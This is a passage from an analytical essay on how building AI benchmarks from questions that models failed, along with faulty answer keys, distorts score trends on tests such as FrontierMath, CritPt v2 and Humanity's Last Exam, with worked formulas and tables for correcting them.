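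The formula shows roughly how large the effect could have been. By April 2025, o4-mini solved around 20% of Tiers 1–3. Since 43% of those problems later turned out to be faulty, that is about 35% of the sound ones. If o4-mini solved the same share of sound Tier 4 drafts, a pool that was 29% faulty would have produced a filtered set that was 38% faulty. The filter would then have added about nine points, and the rest would have been ordinary author mistakes that reviewers missed.

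If o4-mini solved more of the drafts than that, the filter had a larger effect. The pool would have started with 23% faulty problems if o4-mini solved 50% of the sound drafts, and 11% if it solved 80%. Ono's experience suggests that o4-mini solved a fair number of them, but I would be surprised if it solved 80% of problems meant to be harder than Tiers 1–3.

Editing may also have introduced errors. An author who changes a problem so that a chatbot gets it wrong has to work out a new answer, and there is little time to check it at a weekend meeting. The $7,500 reward also gave authors little incentive to consider whether a model's different answer might be right.

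Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4 problems outright, compared with less than 2% of those in Tiers 1–3. The filter may have favoured problems with deeper faults, or research-level problems may be harder to repair.

### What wrong keys do to a series of scores

If a share *e* of the questions have wrong keys, a model's score is roughly (1−*e*) times its score on the sound questions. With *e* at 29%, as in the earlier example, wrong keys leave three marks on a chart:

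- **A lower start.** A model that solves 20% of the sound questions scores 14%.
- **A noise ceiling below 100%.** A perfect model scores 71%.
- **A jump when the makers correct the keys.** A model that solves 80% of the sound questions goes from 57% to 80% overnight, with no gain in ability.

Before correction, wrong keys make progress look slower, because a real gain of ten points shows up as seven. The rebound, by contrast, makes early progress look faster. Wrong keys also lower every model's score by about the same proportion, so they mostly don't change the ranking, as on FrontierMath. A handicap to the filter models would change it.

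Of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, between 29 and 31 were sound, depending on whether the corrected ones included the two public samples. If every error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 60% to 65%. Astra's 98% would have been impossible on that version, and a reader of the old chart might have concluded that AI could not solve the last third of the problems.

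Epoch AI itself misjudged the highest achievable score on Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled more than 100 runs of many models and found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. GPT-5 alone solved 29% in one run and 46% across 32 runs, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none of them.

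From this, Epoch AI guessed that the models of the time could reach at most 70%, however often they tried. It put the error rate at 10%, which it considered conservative because its original estimate was 7% and it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. The remaining 20% or so were probably too hard for those models.

The audit found an error rate of 43%, the same as the share of problems that no run had solved. If these were the same problems, the models of October 2025 had together already solved every problem without an error. The two groups probably don't overlap completely, because a model can sometimes match a faulty key. But a hundred failures in a row are what we would expect from a wrong key, so errors in the test probably caused many of the failures that seemed to show the models' limits. Epoch AI was projecting a score of 70% for the first half of 2026, which may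 not have been possible on the uncorrected problems.

Scores from before and after a correction belong in separate series. A line from GPT-5 Pro's 13% in October 2025 to Fable 5's 88% in June 2026 would mix real progress with the effect of repairs to the test. Joining the two series requires rerunning the older models on the corrected version.

### How to audit the keys

Wrong keys are easiest to find among questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an audit of this kind. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to four models from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

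Those 63 are only 1.2% of the 5,406 questions. But if somebody had kept only the questions a model got wrong, and that model was right on 95% of the sound ones, the 63 would make up about 19% of what was left.

A filtered test can go through the same check:

1. Collect answers from at least four or five strong models by different developers, several times per question. The makers already have the filter models' wrong answers on file, which gives them a first list for nothing.
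2. Flag each question on which most of the models give the same answer and the key has another.
3. Add a random sample of the questions that were not flagged, including some that the models got right.
4. Give each question to two experts in its subject, with the official answer and the models' answer in random order and no sign of which is which. For an unflagged question, use a plausible wrong answer as the second option.
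5. Let the experts decide that the first answer is right, the second is right, both are defensible, or neither is. A third expert settles disagreements.
6. Correct or remove the faulty questions, score all the models again, and publish both sets of results with a list of the changes.

The experts should not know where each answer came from. Agreement among models is only a clue that the key is wrong, because models learn the same misconceptions from the same texts, as TruthfulQA showed. An expert who knows that five leading models agree may accept their answer too easily, and one who knows which answer is official may defer to it. If the answers come with worked solutions, someone should first put them into the same format, since a chatbot's prose is easy to recognise.

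The amount of agreement needed depends on the type of answer. If five models all miss a four-option question and each picks one of the three wrong options at random, they will all agree about 1% of the time, and shared misconceptions make this much more common. With a 12-digit answer, two models independently arriving at the same number is already strong evidence against a key that differs.

The random sample in step 3 matters because flags miss some errors. Models may disagree with each other on a badly worded question, or match a wrong key. On FrontierMath, the first AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems, but the final figure was 42%. Checking only flagged questions also means corrections can hardly ever lower a model's score.

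Suppose a filtered set has 500 questions and 80 of them are flagged. The experts check 40 of the flagged questions and find 30 wrong keys, then check 60 of the other 420 and find 6. The estimate is 75% of 80 plus 10% of 420, or 102 wrong keys, which is 20% of the set, give or take about six points. Counting only the wrong keys among the flagged questions would have given an estimate of 12%. The noise ceiling is then around 80%, so a model that scores 75% has little room to improve its score.

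Outsiders can't check the answer keys of a private test themselves. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned, and that Epoch AI may not share them without OpenAI's written permission. A reader can still ask the test's makers how many keys they have checked since launch, who checked them, and whether the checkers knew the official answer.

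If a program grades the answers, the audit should cover the program too. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection of unsolved mathematics problems because their grading programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. A model that solved either problem might have received no credit.

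## How to correct the slope of a score series

When a later model takes a filtered set, every question it gets right counts as a gain over the filter model, which scored zero on the set at launch. The later model will also fail some questions that the filter model solved, but those failures don't lower its score because the makers removed those questions. A line through scores on a filtered set therefore shows the gains without the losses that offset some of them.

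To put the losses back, start from the whole candidate pool. Let *A*₁ be the filter model's score on the pool. If the filter used one attempt per question, the makers removed a share *A*₁ of the pool and kept the other 1 − *A*₁. A later model answers a share *r* of the removed questions correctly, and a share *q* of the filtered set. Its score on the whole pool, *A*, is the average of the two, weighted by their sizes:

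*A* = *A*₁ × *r* + (1 − *A*₁) × *q*

Solving for *q* gives the score that appears on the chart:

*q* = (*A* − *A*₁ × *r*) / (1 − *A*₁)

This is an accounting identity, so it holds regardless of why the models failed and doesn't require assuming a Beta distribution or unrelated errors. It also works for other filters that remove whole questions, if *A*₁ is the share removed.

If two models have the same pool score, the one that does worse on the removed questions scores higher on the filtered set, because *r* is subtracted.

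### A series with a false first step

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions and the filter model answers 600 correctly, so *A*₁ is 60% and the filtered set has the other 400. Three better models follow at equal intervals, or steps, and each scores 6 points higher on the pool than the one before.

| Model | Pool score (*A*) | Removed questions solved (*r*) | Filtered set (*q*) | Questions gained | Questions lost |
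|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model, logged answers | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Filter model, new run | 60% | 85% | 22.5% | 90 | 90 |
| Later model 1 | 66% | 88% | 33% | 132 | 72 |
| Later model 2 | 72% | 91% | 43.5% | 174 | 54 |
| Later model 3 | 78% | 94% | 54% | 216 | 36 |

On the new run, the filter model gains 90 questions and loses 90, so its pool score stays at 60%. The filtered set includes only the 90 gains, which are 22.5% of its 400 questions. (A U-shaped Beta distribution with *a* = 0.36 and *b* = 0.24 would give these figures.)

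The published scores are 0%, 33%, 43.5% and 54%. Of the first 33-point gain, 22.5 points are rebound and 10.5 come from better performance. Each later step also adds 10.5 points. A straight line through the first two scores reaches 100% about 3 steps after launch, while a line from the second score with the later slope reaches it about 7.4 steps after launch.

The rebound is the same size no matter how soon the second score comes, so an early second score makes the slope look steeper. If a model came out after half a step, with a pool score of 63% and an *r* of 86.5%, it would score 27.75% on the filtered set. A line from zero through that score would reach 100% in less than two steps.

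The false zero's effect on the slope shrinks slowly as more scores are published. The best-fitting line through all four published scores still rises 17.25 points a step, far above 10.5. With ten later models instead of three, the false zero would add only about one point a step.

For a filter model that takes the test again, the identity reduces to *A*₁(1−*r*)/(1−*A*₁). This quantifies Goel's warning that even some randomness can make scores grow faster than ability. If the pool was easy, very little randomness is enough. A model that scores 90% on the pool and would repeat 98% of its right answers rebounds from 0% to 18%, because the questions it loses make up 1.8% of the pool, which is 18% of the number it originally failed.

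Even without the rebound, the filtered line is steeper than the pool's, at 10.5 points a step against 6. That slope is correct for the 400 questions, where later models have most of their room to improve, but not for the whole task. The ratio between the two slopes can also change. In this series, *r* rises 3 points a step and would reach 100% at step 5. From then on, all gains on the pool would have to come from the filtered set, whose scores would rise 15 points a step. A chart of the filtered scores would seem to show AI speeding up, although the pool's score was still rising 6 points a step. Both lines would reach 100% after about 6.7 steps.

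### Four ways to repair the line

Before the slope is corrected, all the scores in the series should come from the same questions, taken under the same conditions. Fixing a test's errors can raise scores sharply. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol's average on the physics test CMT-Benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after experts corrected wrong reference solutions and repaired or excluded flawed questions. A new prompt can also raise scores. Goel notes that using realistic prompts or a test's official software is sometimes enough to show that the paper introducing a "hard" test underestimated the models.

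| Repair | What it takes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the launch score with a new run | Access to the filter model and the filtered set | The filter model's own weaknesses |
| Drop the filter models | Scores for at least two later models | The handicap of models related to the filter models |
| Fit only later outside models | Several unrelated models, and knowledge of which are related | A steeper slope than on the whole pool |
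| Restate scores for the whole pool | The removed questions, or a random sample of them, and a run of each later model on them | No filter bias, but wrong keys remain and the test may be nearly saturated |

In the worked series, running the filter model again changes the first score from 0% to 22.5%, and the line becomes straight. The correction works this well because the later models fail much the same questions as the filter model, as its direct successors might.

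Suppose instead that the later models come from other developers and have the same pool scores, but solve fewer of the removed questions, at 79%, 83% and 87%. Their scores on the filtered set are then 46.5%, 55.5% and 64.5%. After the repair, the first step is still 24 points, while each later step is 9. The extra 15 points come from weaknesses that the filter model doesn't share with the others. An outside model with a pool score of 60% and an *r* of 75% would already have scored 37.5% on launch day.

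The new run should use the original prompt and settings, and averaging several runs is better than relying on one. If the developer has withdrawn the model, as happened with the GPT-3 model behind TruthfulQA, a reader has to calculate the rebound or choose another correction.

Dropping the filter models from the series removes the false zero completely. It loses only the earliest points, and anyone with the published chart can do it. A successor to a filter model may still share its weaknesses, though, and a line that runs from a successor to an outside model will have a false step in the middle.

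For example, suppose the first later model is a successor that scores 33%, and the next two are the outside models, which score 55.5% and 64.5%. Even without the filter model, the line rises 22.5 points in the first step and 9 in the second. The second model would have scored 43.5% if it had also been a successor, so 12 of the 22.5 points come only from the change of developer. Charts of the best score at each date can contain the same kind of jump, because the lead often passes from one company to another.

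**Using only later outside models** leaves out the successors as well, which removes that jump. In the example, the slope is then 9 points a step, free of both the rebound and the filter models' handicap. The difficulty is finding enough models. On a 400-question test with scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The slope between two models one step apart then has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, which falls to about 1.8 with three models over two steps. Developers may also train on similar data without saying so, so deciding which models count as outside is partly a matter of judgement.

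**Scores for the whole pool** are the only correction that gives the rate of progress on all the questions the makers collected. In both versions of the example, these scores are 60%, 66%, 72% and 78%. The filter model's first run is a fair starting point here because its score on the whole pool includes both lucky and unlucky answers.

Later models can be tested on a random sample of the removed questions instead of all of them. With an *r* of about 88%, a sample of 200 gives a pool score with a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling. Test makers who kept their discarded questions can do this with little extra testing.

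Assuming that later models would solve all the unreleased questions keeps the rebound and makes later progress look too slow. In the worked series, this assumption gives scores of 60%, 73.2%, 77.4% and 81.6%, so the first step is 13.2 points and the later ones are 4.2, instead of 6 each time.

Running the filter model again on the filtered set can narrow the range without testing the removed questions. The model's expected score on the pool is still 60%, so a score of 22.5% on the filtered set implies that it would solve 85% of the removed questions (*r* = 85%). A better model of the same kind should solve at least as many, which puts the first later model between 64.2% and 73.2% on the pool. The lower limit is unreliable for outside models, which may have an *r* well below 85%.

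### Why a logit scale does not remove the rebound

Forecasters often convert percentages to logits before they fit a line. The logit of a score *s* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1−*s*). It stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. This makes sense for scores that flatten out as they approach 100%.

But the conversion treats each score separately, so it does not distinguish a 0% that the makers produced by selecting questions the model had failed from a low score on fresh questions. Any error in the first score therefore carries over to its logit.

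Here the stretching makes matters worse. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so the forecaster has to replace it with something, perhaps half a right answer. On the 400-question set that is 0.125%, with a logit of −6.68. The other scores in the worked series are:

| Score | Logit | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125%, in place of 0% | −6.68 | |
| 33% | −0.71 | 5.97 |
| 43.5% | −0.26 | 0.45 |
| 54% | 0.16 | 0.42 |

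The filter model's new run scored 22.5%, which is a logit of −1.24. The rebound therefore makes up 5.45 of the 5.97 units in the first step, or 91%, compared with 68% in percentage points. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice. If the filtered set had 40 questions, half a right answer would be 1.25% and the first step would shrink to 3.66 units, even though the models were the same.

If a new run replaces the zero, the steps are 0.53, 0.45 and 0.42, and the logit scale becomes useful again. The zero has to be replaced before the scores are converted to logits.

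### CritPt v2's hard subset

A filter can be gentle enough that readers hardly need to correct for it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, added a new physics test to its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. The company started with the 70 research-level questions of CritPt v2, removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and kept the other 40 as a hard subset.

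GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40, which is the equivalent of 28.8 questions. If it still solves the 30 removed ones, it solves 58.8 of the 70, or 84%. The same calculation gives the other models' scores:

| Model | Hard subset, 40 questions | All 70, if the removed 30 are solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 69% |

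The scores in the right-hand column are calculated, not measured. They are upper limits because they rest on the assumption that each model would solve all of the removed questions. If Astra solved only 95% of them, its score would be 82%. The assumption is less likely to hold for Kimi, which is weaker than the other models.

This assumption was misleading in the worked series, where the filter model got 15% of the removed questions wrong on a new run. It is much safer here because Artificial Analysis removed a question only if the models answered it correctly in all 35 attempts. A question that each model solves 95% of the time has only a 17% chance of meeting that condition, so nearly all of the 30 that met it are questions these models almost never get wrong.

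A rough estimate of the rebound starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. After 35 right answers in a row, the chance of another is then 36 out of 37, or 97%. On a new run, one of the seven models would get about 0.8 of the 30 removed questions wrong. If its expected score on all 70 stayed the same, it would gain 0.8 of a question on the hard subset, which is 2 points out of 100. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the seven models in its announcement, but even if Astra was one of them, bad luck can't have lowered its 72% by much.

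The kept questions also lower the scores less than a set of questions the models always failed would. A question stays if any of the seven models missed it once, so a strong model may have solved many of the 40 every time. If a model missed a question once, its other attempts still count, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies averaging five runs per question.

Gaps between models still look wider on the hard subset. If both models solve all 30 removed questions, the gap between them is 1.75 times as large on the remaining 40 as on the full 70. Opus leads Kimi by 16 points on the subset, which would be about 9 points on the full set.

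This slightly affects one of the headline results. Artificial Analysis reports that the best open-weight model, Kimi, is 12 points behind the leader on the new index, compared with a gap of 3 on the previous version. The hard subset makes up 10% of the index, so using the 40 questions instead of all 70 adds about 0.7 points to Kimi's deficit. Nearly all of the wider gap must come from the other changes.

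Scores on CritPt v2 shouldn't be plotted on the same line as scores on the original CritPt, because v2 revises the questions and adds a tool for running code. Some of the original questions were faulty. After Sous had experts correct or exclude them, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 94.4% of the remaining 54 questions at least once in four attempts.

### Reweighting by difficulty

Restating scores for the whole pool requires running each new model on the removed questions. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, worked out when those runs are unnecessary. They divide the questions into levels of difficulty and measure a model's accuracy at each level. They call the plot of accuracy against difficulty a system characteristic curve. The model's overall score is the average of these accuracies, weighted by the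 share of questions at each level.

If a filter changes only these shares, the accuracies stay the same. A reader can then recover the original score by weighting the accuracies from the filtered set by the shares in the original pool.

In the earlier pool of 300 questions, for example, the filter kept 10 easy questions, 50 medium ones and 90 hard ones, and the filter model scored 29% on a new run. Its expected accuracies on the three groups are still 90%, 50% and 10%, so weighting each group by one third, as in the pool, brings the score back to 50%.

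This correction works only if some easy questions survived the filter. In the example, ten easy questions account for a third of the result, so the recovered score has a standard error of about four points. A stricter filter would leave no easy questions, and a reader would have to guess the accuracy on them.

The score can be recovered if, at each level of difficulty, the kept questions are like those in the original pool. This means that *p*(*μ*|*h*) must be the same in both sets, where *μ* is a question and *h* is its difficulty. Selecting questions at random within each level guarantees this.

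The difficulty ratings can come from a property of the questions, such as how blurred an image is, but more often they are the average error rate of a group of models. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say that these models should use techniques from before the test makers began adding hard examples, since newer techniques may have been developed in response to those examples.

They tried the method on three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR10 (ten classes of objects). For each collection, they set aside a quarter of the images as the ordinary set. They then made a hard set, taking half from the ordinary set and half from the most difficult of the remaining images. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler one on this hard set, and tested them on hard and ordinary images. They repeated everything 20 times and used five levels of difficulty.

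| Images and network | Score on hard set | Recovered ordinary score | Measured ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, simpler | 70.9% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 80.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simpler | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR10, simpler | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |

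The recovered scores are all within a point of the measured ones, even where the hard set had lowered the score by 18 points. The method was less accurate when the researchers chose equal numbers of hard images from each class. For the simpler network on Fashion-MNIST, it gave 78.8% when the measured score was 75.0%. Balancing the classes had changed which images made up each level. If most of the hard images in a collection show one kind of garment, a balanced selection replaces some of them with other garments, which may be easier or harder for a network than their rating suggests.

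The experiments also show that *r* can fall. When trained on the hard set instead of ordinary images, the simpler network did better on the hardest images but worse on the rest, and its score on ordinary CIFAR10 images was 33.8% rather than 43.2%. The convolutional network's score was lower by less than half a point. Training a model on questions like those in a filtered set could likewise make it worse at the questions the makers removed, while the published line showed only its improvement on the filtered set.

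Questions written to fool a model don't meet the condition for recovering the original score, because their writers look for whatever a particular model gets wrong instead of drawing at random from the hard questions in an existing pool. A question may therefore be hard for that model for a reason that is rare among ordinary questions of the same difficulty. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues state that the original score can't be recovered from such questions unless someone knows exactly how the selection changed the mix. Tests like Adversarial NLI also have no original pool to go back to, since the writers composed the questions during the filtering.

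Filtering an existing pool by one model's failures is an intermediate case. Suppose each question has a difficulty rating based on a group of other models. At each difficulty level, the filter keeps only the questions that the filter model got wrong, so reweighting by difficulty still gives that model and its close relatives scores that are too low. Reweighting may work well for an unrelated model if, among equally difficult questions, the filter model's failures don't help predict the unrelated model's failures. It is therefore a reasonable fifth repair for a series of unrelated models when the test's makers publish the difficulty ratings for the whole pool but not the removed questions.

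### What the record of many benchmarks can show

It would help to know how much steeper the early slopes of filtered tests are in practice. The largest relevant data set is Akhtar and colleagues' study of saturation on 60 language benchmarks. It covers filtered tests such as Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag, Winogrande and Humanity's Last Exam, as well as many unfiltered ones, but it does not measure slope.

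For each test, Akhtar and colleagues took the best and fifth-best scores at one moment and divided the gap by its standard error. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is *e* to the power −*R*². The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. They calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate the results.

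On a test with 1,000 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 86% give an index of 0.79, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. Scores of 4% and 2% give 0.80. A test that no model can do yet may therefore look as saturated on this index as one that is almost solved. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this and call the low-scoring case stagnation. The index would also be the same whether the leading scores had jumped in the first month or risen slowly over five years.

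The study also did not test the effect of filtering. Its six hypotheses concern whether a test is public, multilingual, written by people, multiple-choice, old and widely used, or built from templates. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests were more often saturated and larger ones less often, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only eight of the 60 tests were private.

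Akhtar and colleagues suggest that expert and adversarial design may make a test more resistant to saturation, though they caution that the tests also differ in age. One of their examples of a test that has resisted saturation is BIG-Bench Hard, but the best models had passed 90% on it by early 2025. Some leading developers had stopped reporting scores on it by then, so its leaderboard may mix strong models with older ones. Wide gaps between their scores would make the test look unsaturated. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards leave out new models.

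Filtering can make a test's early slope too steep even if it also makes the test last longer. In the worked series, the filtered set starts at zero and gains 33 points in one step, but it doesn't reach 90% until step 6, while the pool reaches it at step 5.

Another kind of evidence is the time that models took to match people on each test. The makers of Dynabench, a platform where people write new questions to fool current models, drew a chart of this in 2021. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues repeat its figures:

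| Test | Time to reach human level |
|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 15 years |
| ImageNet, photographs | 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1, reading | 2 years |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading with some unanswerable questions | 1 year |
| GLUE, a collection of language tasks | 1 year |

The times get much shorter, but filtering can't be the reason, because the makers of these five tests did not build them from questions a model had failed. Models improved faster, more people worked on each test, and the human scores were not equally demanding. So when models quickly reach the human level on a new test, filtering isn't necessarily the cause. The chart also leaves out the scores between the first one and the human level, where the rebound would appear.

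Neither the saturation study nor the Dynabench chart isolates a filter's effect on slopes. That would require tracking the same models over time on both a filtered set and a random sample of the pool it came from. The closest evidence, from the earlier comparisons, is limited. InstructGPT gained slightly more on the full TruthfulQA than on its unfiltered questions, but this is a single step between two related models. The steep ImageNet-A trend covers many more models, but it plots one score against another rather than against time, and the two sets of photos differed in more than the filter.

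## Worked case: Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 to 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, released it in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The paper describing the test appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

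### The filter

Before an author could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the procedure and name the models in an appendix. The checklist for this test looks like this:

| Entry | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|
| Filter models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview on questions without images |
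| Threshold, exact answers | Keep only if every model fails |
| Threshold, multiple choice | Keep if at most one model succeeds, to allow for lucky guesses |
| Edits | Allowed |
| Pool and set | Over 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 passed, 2,500 in the final set |
| Launch scores | From new runs |

Only 19% of the attempts passed. An author could revise a question and try again, so one question could account for several attempts. If every draft had a 19% chance of passing, an author with five tries would get at least one through 65% of the time. Each model's own failure rate must have been higher than 19%, because an exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong.

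Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers to modify a question if a model got it right by faulty reasoning, for example by changing the number of answer options. This is a sensible way to remove lucky guesses, but it also gave writers a reason to keep editing after a model had succeeded. They also had money at stake, since the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

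People with graduate degrees then reviewed the 13,000 questions and helped their writers improve them. After a second round of review, the organisers published 2,700 questions and kept others private. They finalised the set at 2,500 in April 2025, after removing errors that the public had reported and questions whose answers were easy to find online, and filling some of the gaps from a reserve.

As a second filter, Scale looked for questions whose answers were easy to find online. It ran versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar with and without web search, and flagged questions that a model answered correctly only with search. People then checked the flagged questions by hand. This filter had little effect on the scores of models working without tools, but it removed some of the questions on which search helped most, which helps explain why the first scores of models with search were also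 low.

### What the launch scores already include

| Model | Part in the filter | Launch score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Filter model | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filter model | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Filter model | 4.6% |
| o1 | Filter model | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outside model | 8.5%, text only |
| o3-mini | Outside model, same developer as GPT-4o and o1 | 13.4%, text only |

These are the scores on the final 2,500 questions. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" because they had tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. They attribute the points that the filter models did score to randomness in models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

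On exact-answer questions, every filter model would have scored 0% on its logged answers. The published scores come from new runs, so they already include each model's rebound. The rebound can't be larger than the launch score, so it was below 3 points for GPT-4o and no more than about 8 for o1. A trend line that starts from the published scores needs no correction for a false zero. The rebound was small partly because each question had to get past a panel of four to six models.

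The filter also affects the calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence in its answers is from its actual accuracy. At launch, the errors were mostly above 80%, which Scale Labs calls strong evidence that models make things up. But a test built from a model's own failures will make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 80% confident on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, which is perfect calibration. If test makers keep only the 200 it got wrong, it will still be about 80% confident on them but will get hardly any right. The models of 2024 may well have been overconfident, but a filtered set exaggerates the problem.

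### Weaker models that scored above GPT-4o

GPT-4o's 2.7% is the lowest of the 55 scores on Scale's list. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a snapshot from 1 April 2025, lets readers compare GPT-4o with other models of its time. The lowest score in the snapshot has no name beside it, but it is almost certainly GPT-4o's. The snapshot's error margins imply about 2,360 questions, so its scores come from the text questions in the earlier set of 2,700.

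| Model | Score, text questions | Part in the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 5.5% ± 0.9 | None |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 4.7% ± 0.9 | None |
| o1-mini | 4.1% ± 0.8 | Filter model |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.0% ± 0.8 | None, but an older relative of a filter model |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.8% ± 0.8 | None, but a smaller relative of a filter model |
| Lowest score, apparently GPT-4o | 2.6% ± 0.6 | Filter model |

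Llama 3.2 scored about three points higher than GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL about two points higher, both well beyond the margins of error, though few people would have called either model stronger than GPT-4o. The gaps for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash are less certain, since their margins overlap with GPT-4o's. o1-mini's low position fits the same pattern. It was trained to reason at length and was good at mathematics, the largest subject in the test, but it scored below two open models that don't reason at length before answering.

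So the filter probably did lower the scores of the models used in it, but the multiple-choice questions suggest that the weaker models' lead means little. About a quarter of the test is multiple-choice, with at least five options per question. A model that failed every exact-answer question and picked options at random would score 4.8% if each multiple-choice question had five options, and 3% if each had eight. The weaker models' scores of 4% to 5.5% could come mostly from guessing. GPT-4o may have scored lower because it kept choosing the same wrong options that had got those questions past the filter. Phan and colleagues note that models can do worse than chance on the multiple-choice questions.

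For o1, the best comparison at launch is DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, which performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. R1 scored 8.5% on the text questions, and o1 scored 8.0% on all the questions. The half-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so o1's handicap was probably no more than two points. o1's handicap matters more for the trend than GPT-4o's, because o1 had the highest launch score of the filter models and a chart of the best scores would start from it.

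### The climb from 8% to 55%

Scale has tested every model on its list without tools, on all the public questions, and at the least random setting where one is available. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers with the key. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists some of the models with their scores as of 1 May 2026.

| Model or date | Best score on Scale's list |
|---|---|
| o1, at launch in January 2025 | 8.0% ± 1.1 |
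| GPT-5, released in August 2025 | 25.3% ± 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025 | 37.5% ± 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, leader on 1 May 2026 | 46.4% ± 2.0 |
| Leader in late 2026 | 54.8% ± 1.9 |

Taking all the scores from one evaluator avoids false jumps of several points. For example, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over five runs on the text questions only. That is three points more than Scale measured. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* also leaves out the image questions. Its highest score, 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, is close to Scale's latest figure, which suggests that the general level is right. But a trend line that switched from one list to the other could show a gain or loss caused only by the change of evaluator.

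Scores rose quickly at first. By 1 April 2025, the best score on the text questions was 18.6%, against 8.6% for DeepSeek-R1 on the same list. R1 had no part in the filter, so this ten-point gap includes neither o1's rebound nor o1's handicap. Measuring progress from the logged answers, at zero, would count up to 8 points of o1's rebound as progress. Measuring from the published scores avoids that mistake and leaves only o1's handicap, which is perhaps two points.

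The later climb can't be rebound either, because rebound happens only once. Every leader from GPT-5 onwards was an outside model, although GPT-5 and the Gemini models come from developers whose earlier models helped filter the questions. Since then, the top score has risen almost 30 points, from GPT-5's 25.3% to the latest 54.8%. Even if the full two-point handicap applied at the start of the series, it would explain less than a twentieth of the 47 points gained since launch.

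The timing fits this reading, because the climb did not slow down after the first step. The best score rose by about 2.5 points a month between January and August 2025, and by about 4 a month between August and November. (The models changed in kind during this period, since long reasoning before an answer became normal, and some developers published scores from runs with search and code. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because Scale's list excludes such runs.)

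The rise is real, but the questions were selected because the models of 2024 failed them. Since 19% of the logged attempts passed the filter, a rise of 47 points on the filtered questions adds just under 9 points to the score across all logged attempts. Later models will also have improved on the rejected drafts, which would add to that figure. The series therefore gives a fair rate of progress on these 2,500 questions but overstates the rate on expert questions in general.

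### How many of the keys are wrong

Phan and colleagues had experts re-examine the public questions, and they estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of them. In a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%.

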